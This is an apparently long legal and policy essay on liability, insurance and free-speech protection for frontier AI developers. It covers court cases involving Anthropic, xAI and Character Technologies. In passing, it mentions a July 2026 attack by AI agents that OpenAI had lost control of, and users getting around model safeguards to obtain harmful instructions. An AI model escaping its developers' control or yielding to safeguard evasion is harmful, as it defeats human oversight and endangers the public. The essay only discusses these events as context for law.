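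A bipartisan group of senators wants the makers and users of advanced models to face criminal as well as civil liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Shavell noted that the threat of prison can influence people with too little money to fear damages. That threat might deter an executive at a frontier developer more than any fine the company could pay.

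Other proposals rely on private inspectors. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to audit how they manage risks. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme that lets up to five such organisations certify AI companies. Certification would help a company in court but would not fully protect it. Weil objects that inspectors chosen and paid by developers will tend to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer, by contrast, would lose its own money if it underestimated a risk.

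Liability may also have unwelcome effects. Ramakrishnan warns that fear of lawsuits could discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, which is a good reason to combine liability with reporting duties like those in SB 53. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could greatly increase the cost of insuring against injury and so harm the people it is meant to protect.

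A developer would probably find it harder to challenge these proposals as violations of its liberty than to challenge a ban, because most of them let it release what it likes and pay for any harm. Compulsory insurance is more restrictive, because a developer could not lawfully release a model that no insurer would cover. A rule that developers must own enough to pay for any harm would be stricter still, because no developer owns the $10 trillion that a catastrophe might cost.

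### Whether limited liability weakens a company's claim

Critics who call limited liability a privilege usually mean that someone else pays for it. In *Piercing the Corporate Veil, Financial Responsibility, and the Limits of Limited Liability*, Millon calls it a subsidy to shareholders that should not protect illegitimate behaviour. Verstein adds that states compete for incorporation fees and so gain from expanding limited liability, even when it imposes disproportionate costs on victims. It seems to follow that a company whose owners accept such a subsidy cannot complain about rules that protect the people paying for it.

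The libertarian writer Stephan Kinsella (2008) argues that anyone who calls limited liability for accidents a privilege must first show that shareholders ought to pay for wrongs that a company's employees commit. Lenders and suppliers also help the company operate, and nobody expects them to pay. This is a fair point about someone who owns shares through an index fund and has no say in what the company does, but it is less convincing for a founder who controls the company and decides to release a dangerous model.

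Even if limited liability is a privilege, it accounts for only part of the victims' uncompensated losses. In the $10 trillion example, the company pays $1 trillion, leaving $9 trillion uncompensated. If victims could collect another $2 trillion from shareholders, $7 trillion would remain. An individual who trained the same model alone, however rich, could not pay for the damage either, nor could a partnership, whose members have no limited liability. If the state may require precautions because whoever creates a risk could never compensate its victims, it may require them of everyone who creates such a risk, whether or not they have formed a company.

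Limited liability matters more for smaller disasters. Suppose the harm is $3 trillion and the precaution costs $1 billion a year, with the other figures unchanged. A company with $1 trillion would decline the precaution, because it would reduce the company's expected liability by only $0.5 billion a year. If victims could collect the full $3 trillion from the company and its shareholders, the reduction would be $1.5 billion, and the company would buy the precaution. Limited liability causes the company to take too little care in this case, so the state can fairly ask it to accept safety rules or insurance in return. A company could answer this argument by having its shareholders give up their protection for AI accidents, but it would probably find few investors.

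A developer might propose that the state leave it free to act and make it pay for any harm afterwards. People often accept this arrangement from one another, but it works only if the person responsible can pay and money can make up for the harm. Neither condition is met when a disaster kills thousands of people and bankrupts the company. The state therefore has good reason to act in advance, through safety rules or, in some cases, a lawsuit to stop the work.

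The same reasoning applies to a university, which has no shareholders but also could not pay for a catastrophe. A university laboratory that trained a frontier model would have no better claim than a company to avoid precautions by promising to pay for any damage later.

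## Whose speech a model and its outputs are

To object to a safety rule on free speech grounds, a developer must show that the rule restricts somebody's speech. Developers write source code, publish research and decide how their models should behave. Training sets a model's weights, and the trained model produces outputs such as text and images. Several people could claim a speech right in each of these, and others could argue that it is nobody's speech.

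| | The developer or its staff | Users | Listeners | No one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Programmers explain methods in it | Some users rewrite it | Other programmers learn from it | It only runs a machine |
| Published research | Researchers report their findings | Users rarely help write it | Readers want the findings | Hardly anyone argues this |
| Design choices | They express the developer's values | Users who customise a model make some of them | People want models with different outlooks | They are quality control |
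| Weights | They result from the developer's choices | Users who train a model further change them | Researchers can study them | An algorithm sets them and people can't read them |
| Outputs | The developer's training shaped them | Users ask for them and may publish them | People learn from them | Nobody chose the words |

### Code, research and weights

Courts first considered whether source code is speech in disputes about encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but export rules required a licence. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts that a federal court agreed with him that the rules restrained his speech, because cryptographers use code to explain ideas to one another. The Ninth Circuit upheld that ruling in 1999, but it later withdrew its opinion and the government relaxed the rules. Other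 appeals courts have since accepted that source code can be expressive but have let the state regulate what the code does. In *Corley* (2001), for example, the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs.

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train and run models. This protection is of limited help to frontier developers because they keep most of this code secret, and secret code communicates very little to the public.

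Published research has the strongest claim to protection as speech, and that protection most obviously belongs to the researchers who write it. Mark and Scher consider a law that would classify dangerous AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapons. Enforcing it would mean stopping people from publishing, which courts allow only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The government failed this test in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Mark and Scher doubt that AI research could meet the test without hard evidence of its destructive power. The July 2026 attack by agents that OpenAI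 had lost control of is evidence of danger, but it would not justify suppressing a particular paper unless the paper made such an attack much easier.

Weights are different because nobody writes them. Mark and Scher argue that engineers can't discuss trillions of numbers one by one, and that the numbers instruct a machine instead of informing a person. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Bernstein's case concerned only source code, so the Ninth Circuit left open whether object code is protected. Mark and Scher wrongly say that the court refused to protect it.

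A developer could reply that scientists learn a great deal by studying published weights. This gives scientists some claim against a rule that would stop them from sharing weights for research. But scientists also learn from virus samples, and the state may still control who receives those samples. The weights of a frontier model are dangerous because of what people can do by running them, and a rule aimed at this danger need not restrict what scientists say about the weights.

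### Design choices and *Moody v. NetChoice*

A developer can also claim that it speaks by deciding how its model should behave. Anthropic, for example, trains its models to follow a written "constitution". A developer might compare this to the work of a newspaper editor, who shapes the paper without writing every article.

The most relevant ruling is the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), which concerned 2021 Florida and Texas laws limiting how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. According to SCOTUSblog's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, the justices unanimously sent both cases back because the lower courts had not analysed the challenges properly. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own standards, much as parade organisers do when they choose who may march. But she said in a footnote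 that the opinion did not address algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online" and apply no standards of the platform's own.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with the majority but doubted that every automated choice is expressive. She imagined a platform's owners who "hand the reins to an AI tool" and tell it to remove hateful posts. She asked whether any human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice if a language model decides what counts as hateful. She thought such technology might weaken the connection between removing a post and a person's right to decide which ideas deserve expression. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog written mostly by law professors, notes that Barrett was one of only five justices to join the majority opinion in full. Three other justices, led by Justice Samuel Alito, also questioned whether an algorithm's decisions are as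 expressive as a person's.

Barrett's example suggests that an AI developer's best claim covers the values its staff deliberately choose. A law ordering developers to make their models praise the governor would override such a choice, but a law against giving out recipes for nerve agents usually would not, since developers already train their models to refuse. When a model gives the recipe anyway, its training has failed, and nobody at the company chose the answer.

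Lower courts have begun to use the *Moody* footnote. JOLT Digest reports that judges relied on it when they allowed the District of Columbia's suit against Meta and New York's suit against TikTok to continue. In June, Calvert (2026) found in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* that judges were still working out what the decision means for algorithms.

Companies also take a risk when they claim an algorithm's choices as their own speech. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. Huddleston (2026) explains in *New Moderator's Dilemma* that the Third Circuit held that this protection did not cover TikTok's recommendations because, under *Moody*, they were TikTok's own speech. A developer that claimed its model's answers as its own speech would find it harder to disown them if someone sued over harm they caused. Developers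 therefore have a practical reason to rely on their users' rights.

### The case for protecting outputs

The best-known argument for protecting outputs relies mainly on the rights of those users. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) assume that AI programs have no rights and, as far as anyone can tell, no self to express, so any protection must come from people's rights.

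Volokh and colleagues first consider developers, comparing a company that selects training data and adjusts a model's answers to a publisher that hires reporters and gives them procedures to follow. They admit that this argument may cover too much, since companies take many actions that affect what they say, including hiring and firing, and the First Amendment presumably doesn't protect all of those actions. Developers also never see most of what their models write. Volokh and colleagues conclude that the question of developers' rights may be hard, and that users' rights may make it unnecessary to answer.

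Volokh and colleagues rely mainly on the right to listen. The Supreme Court has protected advertising, corporate speech and foreign propaganda largely for the sake of the audience. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law that made the Post Office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the addressees' rights, so it did not matter whether the foreign senders had any. Similarly, Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though he has no constitutional rights himself. Volokh and colleagues imagine a state restricting AI output that criticises the government or discusses abortion, which would keep voters from hearing arguments they might find persuasive.

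Users also have rights as speakers, because they use AI to draft and edit what they publish. Courts protect filming the police, although filming is not itself speech, because people can show others the recording. Volokh and colleagues think using AI deserves the same protection as using a camera. They would still allow some disclosure rules, since more information generally helps listeners. In *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, Volokh (2024) adds that existing exceptions to free speech protection, such as defamation, also apply to AI.

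International law states the right to listen more explicitly than the First Amendment does. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart" information, and the European Convention on Human Rights also protects the freedom to receive it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (2026), which introduces Evelyn Mary Aswad's article on how international law applies to AI outputs, treats the rights of the AI programs' creators as a separate issue.

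### The case against

Salib (2024) argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that speech gets full protection only when someone with First Amendment rights is communicating. He then considers each possible speaker of an AI's outputs and concludes that none meets this condition.

A video game designer has a message and builds the game to convey it, whereas the makers of a language model want a system that can discuss anything. GPT-4 can describe how the western corn rootworm mates, but OpenAI's engineers probably have no message to convey about that. Training a model to have good values doesn't make its outputs the developer's speech either. If a mother teaches her child to be kind and the child says "I love Aunt Jennifer", the mother hasn't said it and may not feel the same way.

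Users aren't speaking either, at least when the model first produces an answer. Salib imagines Amber asking her friend Betty for a haiku. Betty writes it, so the poem is Betty's speech until Amber adopts it by reciting it. A user who posts an AI's slogan adopts it in the same way. But a safety rule could restrict what a model produces without punishing anyone for repeating it.

The model might count as the speaker, but it has no US constitutional rights. Salib points out that the same is true of Belgians in Belgium and, according to one appeals court, of a talking cat. The company can't claim the outputs as its own speech either, because its speech rights derive from people's rights and nobody in the company is speaking when the model produces them.

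Salib accepts that listeners still have an interest in AI outputs but thinks the Constitution protects it only weakly when the speaker has no rights. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the government refused to admit a Belgian Marxist whom Stanford had invited to speak. The Supreme Court recognised that American professors had an interest in hearing him but upheld the refusal because the government had a legitimate reason. Two years later, in *Pell v. Procunier*, the Court let California's prisons refuse journalists face-to-face interviews with particular prisoners. Salib infers that a genuine and legitimate reason should also be enough to regulate AI outputs. When people use AI as a tool for their own speech, he would apply intermediate scrutiny.

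### Where the two sides disagree

Volokh and colleagues leave open whether a model's outputs are its developer's speech, although Salib presents them as believing that outputs often are. Salib mainly disagrees with them about how strongly the Constitution protects people who want to hear a speaker that has no rights.

Volokh and colleagues have the better reading of the precedents. The Court based *Lamont* on people's right to receive propaganda, whereas Salib explains it as a case about forcing them to identify themselves as its readers. Judges usually defer to officials on entry to the country, the subject of *Kleindienst*, and on prison security, the subject of *Pell*. Salib replies that immigration alone cannot explain *Kleindienst*, because in 1945 the Court applied a strict standard to protect a foreign union organiser from deportation. But the organiser already lived in the United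 States, and courts have long given the government more freedom to keep people out than to expel them.

Salib is more convincing about who is speaking, since it is hard to see how a company communicates an answer that nobody there thought of or would endorse. His account also leaves people free to publish a model's outputs. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that denying protection to AI content would "excise human agency" from communication.

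A law banning only instructions for making the nerve agent VX might be upheld under either account, because even strict scrutiny allows a narrow law against chemical attacks. The accounts differ more over a wider ban. Users often find ways around a model's safeguards, so Salib wants regulators to be able to act when a model explains how to make tear gas or rat poison, because such answers could be a sign that it would also help with VX. Strict scrutiny might rule this out as too broad. But a regulator could treat the answers as evidence that the safeguards are weak and require the developer to improve them, without forbidding anyone to learn about rat poison.

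Under Salib's weaker standard, a state might cite *Kleindienst*, which upheld a law directed at communist views in particular, to defend a ban on chatbots that express some unpopular opinion. Salib suspects that the case may not extend that far, but it would be safer to say outright that it does not.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A Florida lawsuit was the first prominent test of these arguments. Fourteen-year-old Sewell Setzer III killed himself after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot made by Character Technologies, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. Character Technologies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that its users had a right to receive what the chatbot wrote. The law firm Mintz (2025) reports that the company also quoted Justice Scalia's remark in *Citizens United* that the First Amendment is written in terms of "speech", not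 speakers.

In May 2025 Conway let most of the case continue. She accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". The company had compared its chatbots to characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects. According to Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?*, Conway questioned the comparison because people communicate with players through game characters, and she was not convinced that anyone communicates with users through a chatbot.

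So the company identified someone who could hold the right but failed to show that there was any speech for it to protect. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes the company's position as odd because it was neither the listener nor, apparently, the publisher. Scalia's remark did not help the company much, because a law can protect speech from any source and still leave open whether a particular string of words is speech.

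Free speech groups objected to the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls Conway's analysis cursory, and CDT and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) supported an immediate appeal. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her order. The order doesn't bind other judges, and Conway left room to change her mind once she had more evidence.

### Why it matters who holds the right

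Mark and Scher disagree with Salib about outputs. They expect courts to protect text that users create with a language model as the users' own speech, even when the model distorts what they meant, but not to give the model its own rights. On their view, requiring developers to get a licence before releasing a model could therefore restrict speech, although the weights are not speech.

Mark and Scher still think a licensing system could survive. Courts accept some systems that require permission before speech if the standards are clear, officials decide promptly, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. If a court decided that the safety tests targeted the content of outputs, the system would also have to pass strict scrutiny. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to train terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution,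 without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States.

A user's right is useful against a rule that controls what a model may tell people. It has much less force against a limit on training, because a training run gives the public nothing to read. Restricting the tools people use to speak can also violate speech rights. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, but that tax singled out the press. A limit on all training runs above a certain size, adopted because the resulting models could help kill people, would be harder to describe as an attack on what users want to read or write.

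The moral answer is similar. If a state forbids chatbots to criticise its governor, it wrongs the people who wanted to hear or use the criticism. The developer may lose customers, but it has been silenced only if its staff had deliberately chosen to convey that criticism.

Suppose a state required an outside evaluator to check whether each new frontier model would help someone make a biological weapon. The test itself would not stop anyone from speaking or listening. The developer could object to the expense, but courts would apply only rational basis review to that objection. If officials used the results to ban ordinary biology lessons, users would have a serious complaint, and the developer could probably raise it in court, as Character Technologies did for its users. An order to publish the results would raise a separate issue, because the published report would be the developer's own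 statement.

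## What happened when AI companies claimed free speech in court

By December 2026, AI developers had gone to court on free speech grounds against three kinds of government action. Anthropic accused the federal government of punishing it for its views on AI safety. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, challenged a California law that requires it to publish information about its training data. It also challenged Colorado and Minnesota laws that restrict what AI products may do. None of these disputes concerned a catastrophic risk law like SB 53, but they give some idea of how a challenge to SB 53 might go.

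### Punishing a company for its advocacy

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms of use for the military prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts that Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, because it did not think Claude was safe for either use.

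The dispute became public in January 2026, when newspapers reported on the talks and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two statutes. Challenges under these statutes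 go to different courts, so Anthropic sued in both California and Washington.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* sets out the test for retaliation. A company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. If the company shows all three, the government must prove that it would have done the same thing even without the speech.

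The government argued that Anthropic's position on the contract was conduct, not speech, and that it would not have acted against Anthropic if the company had accepted the clause. Lin replied that the government instead had to show it would have taken the same measures against a company that refused the clause and said nothing in public. She doubted this because a department that only disliked a supplier's terms could stop buying from it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) states that the department did not have to use Claude and could still move to other suppliers.

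On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on its main claims without a trial, because the important facts were undisputed. The government's whole justification for the designation was a four-page memorandum, in which it said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". By the time of the ruling, the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after the military had installed it.

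The government also asked for the more lenient test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), which courts use when a public body disciplines its own employees or contractors. Under that test, a judge weighs the speaker's interest against the government's interest in running its operations. Lin held that it did not apply, because only a government, not an ordinary customer, can tell other companies not to deal with Anthropic. She added that the government would lose under *Pickering* too, since it had offered no evidence that national security required measures this broad.

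Anthropic lost its case in Washington. In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court there, refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges found that Anthropic had not shown that the dispute was discouraging it from speaking during the litigation, according to the order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September the court upheld the designation, two to one.

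Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, agreed that the First Amendment "squarely protects Anthropic's advocacy" and that the designation harmed the company. But in the passages that Reason quotes, he found that the advocacy had not caused the designation. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the department still gave it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The department kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay and made the designation only when Anthropic finally refused the clause. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the designation, so she did not rule on the free speech claim.

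Katsas's timeline is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the department had long tolerated the usage limits as well as the advocacy. It had asked for the new clause in autumn 2025, but the press coverage, Hegseth's ultimatum and Anthropic's final refusal all came in the first two months of 2026, so it is hard to tell from the order of events whether the department acted because of the refusal or the publicity. Hegseth's threat helps the government, because he tied it to the clause and made it two days before Amodei's public refusal. But the department's memorandum treats Anthropic's public statements as part of the risk.

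The two courts also considered different measures. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a designation that kept Claude out of the department's supply chain, and a disagreement over contract terms could plausibly explain that. Lin also reviewed an order covering agencies with no military role and a ban on private companies' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. That disagreement doesn't explain either of these well, so her finding of retaliation is most convincing for them.

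The disagreement may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

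Both courts accepted that the government may not punish an AI company for criticising the government's views on AI. This would protect a developer that campaigned against SB 53, but it would not exempt the developer from the law. If California's attorney general sought a penalty a week after a developer criticised the governor, the developer could allege retaliation. The state could answer that it would have brought the same case against a developer that had kept quiet. The state could prove this more easily where the law sets a clear duty, such as reporting an incident within 15 days. An official who could refuse a licence on vague grounds could more easily hide a grudge, which is a good reason to write precise standards into any licensing law.

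### Whether limits on use are speech

The D.C. Circuit assumed that refusing a contract clause is different from speaking. If Anthropic's limits on how people may use Claude were protected speech, the court's finding that Anthropic was designated because it refused the clause would support the company's free speech claim rather than defeat it.

Neither court decided this. In March Lin left open whether private contract negotiations alone could count as protected speech. In August she went further and held that Anthropic was speaking when it told the department, both privately and publicly, about its limits and the reasons for them. But explaining a limit is different from imposing one, and Guariglia (2026) notes in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, that Lin did not say whether a company's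 choices about how people use its technology are speech in their own right. Lin also did not rule on Anthropic's argument that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint.

EFF and its allies had asked her to go further. Their *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's design choices, including Claude's safeguards, as well as what the company says about them.

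A related argument relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023). Lorie Smith, a web designer in Colorado, wanted to make wedding websites only for opposite-sex couples, but the state's anti-discrimination law would have required her to make them for same-sex couples too. The Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force her to create websites expressing a message she rejected. In *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, Özden argues that the government similarly could not force Anthropic to build a model with values the company rejects.

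Özden, who wrote the article as a law student at Cornell, argues that making Claude involves expression at two stages. First, Anthropic's staff write its constitution. Then researchers train the model on that document, judging whether it refuses too many requests or has become too preachy. The finished weights carry the resulting values, much as a website's code carries its designer's message.

This argument does not depend on whether Claude's answers are Anthropic's speech, so the company could use it without accepting responsibility for everything Claude writes. It would also apply if the government ordered a company to train a propaganda model and hand over the weights, then ran the model itself, a case that an argument based on outputs might miss.

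The argument fits the facts of Anthropic's dispute less well. Özden thinks the department objected to Claude's constitution, and he cites public remarks by Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits in the military's usage policy were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used Claude. To accept the new clause, it would have had to delete two promises from a contract, not retrain a model. Özden's argument would be much stronger if Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act to order a model trained without Anthropic's values.

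*303 Creative* does not explain how to tell an expressive product from an ordinary one, because Colorado had agreed that Smith's websites would be expressive. A government defending an AI law would be unlikely to concede the same about model weights, which nobody can read as they would read a wedding website, so the developer would have to show that the weights are expressive.

It is also less clear whose expression a developer would be defending. Smith owned her company alone and planned to design the websites herself, so the Court did not need to separate her convictions from the company's. Özden takes a sentence from the Court's opinion and replaces Smith's name with that of Amanda Askell, the Anthropic philosopher who wrote most of Claude's constitution. The constitution may well express Askell's values, but Anthropic decides whether to use it and could replace it with one she disagreed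 with. Her freedom of expression therefore supports the company's claim only while the company chooses to build what she and her colleagues believe in.

If courts accepted the argument, they would apply strict scrutiny to laws that tell developers which values to train into a model. Özden gives the example of a law against knowingly training civilian robots to kill people. He suggests that a legislature could avoid the problem by requiring that the robots not kill people, since a manufacturer could then comply by adding a physical lock or a software filter, without changing the training. A law on chemical weapons could likewise require a developer to prevent its model from giving usable instructions for a nerve agent, and let the developer choose between training, filters and restricted access. This approach would be sensible even if Özden is wrong, because developers may find better safeguards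 than legislators would.

Özden also argues that SB 53 and the RAISE Act are content-neutral and would get only rational basis review. This seems right for the duty to follow a published safety framework. But Özden reaches that conclusion too quickly for the duty to publish one, because California requires the framework to cover particular subjects. xAI's case against California is a better guide to how courts will treat that duty.

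### Requiring disclosure

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of the data they used to train their models. The summary must cover, among other things, where the datasets came from, whether they include copyrighted or personal information, and when the developer collected them. xAI sued shortly before the first deadline of 1 January 2026, claiming that the law compelled it to speak and took its trade secrets without compensation.

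In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. The judge applied the *Central Hudson* test for commercial speech and concluded that xAI was unlikely to win its free speech claim. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that California defended the ruling by arguing that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in informing the public. The judges heard argument on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

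*Central Hudson* is easier for the state to satisfy than strict scrutiny, but harder than the *Zauderer* test that courts often apply to factual disclosures. A disclosure law that passes *Central Hudson* should therefore also pass *Zauderer*. The Ninth Circuit could uphold the judge's decision under either test, so a win for California might not settle which test applies to AI developers.

xAI's best point is that a summary of training data is not an advertisement. Nobody posting it is offering to sell anything, and a court that defined commercial speech narrowly might apply strict scrutiny to an order to post it. California can reply that the summary describes a product the company sells, and that customers and others affected by the product use it to decide how to deal with the company.

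The summary's readers also matter to the moral argument. Popular AI describes an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok learned from one of her drawings. The summary might tell her which dataset to check and when xAI collected it, although AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works. If a company's commercial speech deserves protection because it informs people like her, that is a weak reason to let the company withhold the information. Trade secrets are a better reason, because a detailed account of a dataset could help competitors copy it. But trade secret protection concerns the company's property, and a legislature can address that concern by requiring less detail or allowing redactions, as SB 53 does.

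A ruling for California would help the state defend the factual parts of SB 53, such as a model's release date and intended uses, but would help less with the summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, which depend on judgment. But preventing mass deaths is a more important aim than helping consumers learn about training data. The state would still have to show that publication advances that aim, perhaps because it lets outside experts find mistakes in a developer's tests.

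A ruling for xAI would do more damage, because if the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to laws that require companies to disclose plain facts about a product, every duty to publish under SB 53 would be open to challenge in California. The reports that developers send privately to the Office of Emergency Services would be easier to defend, since the state collects them to respond to emergencies and does not make the developer address the public. The duty to comply with a safety framework would also be less open to challenge, but if a court struck down the duty to write one, developers would have nothing definite to comply with.

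### Restricting what products do

xAI's other two suits concern laws that regulate an AI system's behaviour. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 told developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination. xAI sued in April 2026, before the law took effect, arguing that it would have to change Grok's answers to match the state's opinions about discrimination. The federal Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. In May Colorado replaced the Act with a narrower law that relies more on telling people when an automated system has affected a decision about them. The legislature thus dropped the duty xAI had attacked before any judge had ruled on whether it restricted speech.

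Whether a court treats an AI regulation as a limit on speech or on conduct probably depends on what the system is doing. When a bank uses a model to reject a loan application, the applicant objects to losing the loan, not to the model's words. The Supreme Court has long treated such cases as conduct. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), it said that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring may require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign, even though the sign consists of words. For regulations of conduct, the natural test would be rational basis review, or at most intermediate scrutiny.

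A chatbot's answer to a question about the causes of inequality is different, because the user is asking for ideas. If Colorado had penalised xAI for answers like that, *303 Creative* would have been a serious obstacle. xAI could also argue that the state had taken a side in a political debate, because the Act's definition of discrimination excluded efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. A safety law, such as one against helping users make nerve agents, is much less open to this objection, because that kind of help has little to do with political opinion.

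Minnesota's more specific law bans "nudification" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude image. Grok came under investigation in several countries in January 2026 after users had it undress real people in photographs. xAI's suit against the ban makes the problem of outputs hard to avoid, because the law targets the kind of picture a tool makes.

That makes strict scrutiny possible, but the state could still win. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), Minnesota's supreme court upheld a ban on sharing private sexual images without consent, finding it narrowly tailored to a compelling interest in protecting the people shown. Fake images can cause similar humiliation. xAI might rely on *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated child pornography, partly because making it involved no real children. But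 that case is not closely comparable, because a nudification tool starts with a photograph of a real person.

Minnesota's ban on tools is harder to defend than the law in *Casillas*, which punished people for sharing particular images, because the ban applies before anyone has made an image. It could also prevent harmless uses, such as an artist altering a photograph of a consenting adult. The state answers that a tool can produce thousands of images faster than courts can deal with the people who share them.

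A ban on releasing models that give expert help with biological weapons would work similarly, since it would remove a capability before anyone had misused it. The state would have a stronger case because the harm could be far greater and cannot be undone, and because few people have a lawful need for such help. But the state would have to define the capability carefully, because a ban that also covered ordinary questions about infectious disease would face the same objection that Minnesota faces over consenting adults. SB 53 doesn't forbid any particular output, so the Colorado and Minnesota suits matter mostly for stronger laws such as SB 1047, which California considered.

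### Rights the courts took for granted

The judges in Anthropic's cases did not ask why a company has freedom of speech. Lin treated Amodei as speaking on Anthropic's behalf and did not ask whether its shareholders or employees shared his views. Katsas said in one sentence that the First Amendment protected the company's advocacy. The government argued that a contract dispute involved no speech. It did not argue that a company cannot be a speaker, and after *Citizens United* it had little reason to. In xAI's California case, too, the choice between *Central Hudson* and a stricter test was about how much protection the speech deserved.

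In 1906 the Supreme Court limited the liberty protected by the Fourteenth Amendment to natural persons. Lin, again briefly, held that Anthropic had a "protectible liberty interest" under the Fifth Amendment, which restrains the federal government in similar words. She relied on a doctrine that applies when the government damages someone's reputation and also takes away a legal benefit. The leading case, *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), concerned public notices that named people as excessive drinkers and barred others from selling them alcohol. Lin reasoned that the government had similarly harmed Anthropic by labelling it an adversary and removing its right to compete for federal work. A week earlier the D.C. Circuit had applied the same doctrine to Hesai, a company that the Defense Department had listed as a "Chinese military company".

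The liberty right gave Anthropic only notice and a chance to respond before the government acted, not a right to do business. Such a right is easy to justify even if companies have no moral standing. The department warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Given the chance, Anthropic could have explained that it had no access to the installed models, and the government might have avoided a serious mistake. A safety regulator that planned to declare a developer dangerous and bar it from the market would have the same reason to hear the developer first, except in an emergency. SB 53 largely meets this standard because the attorney general has to go to court to collect a penalty.

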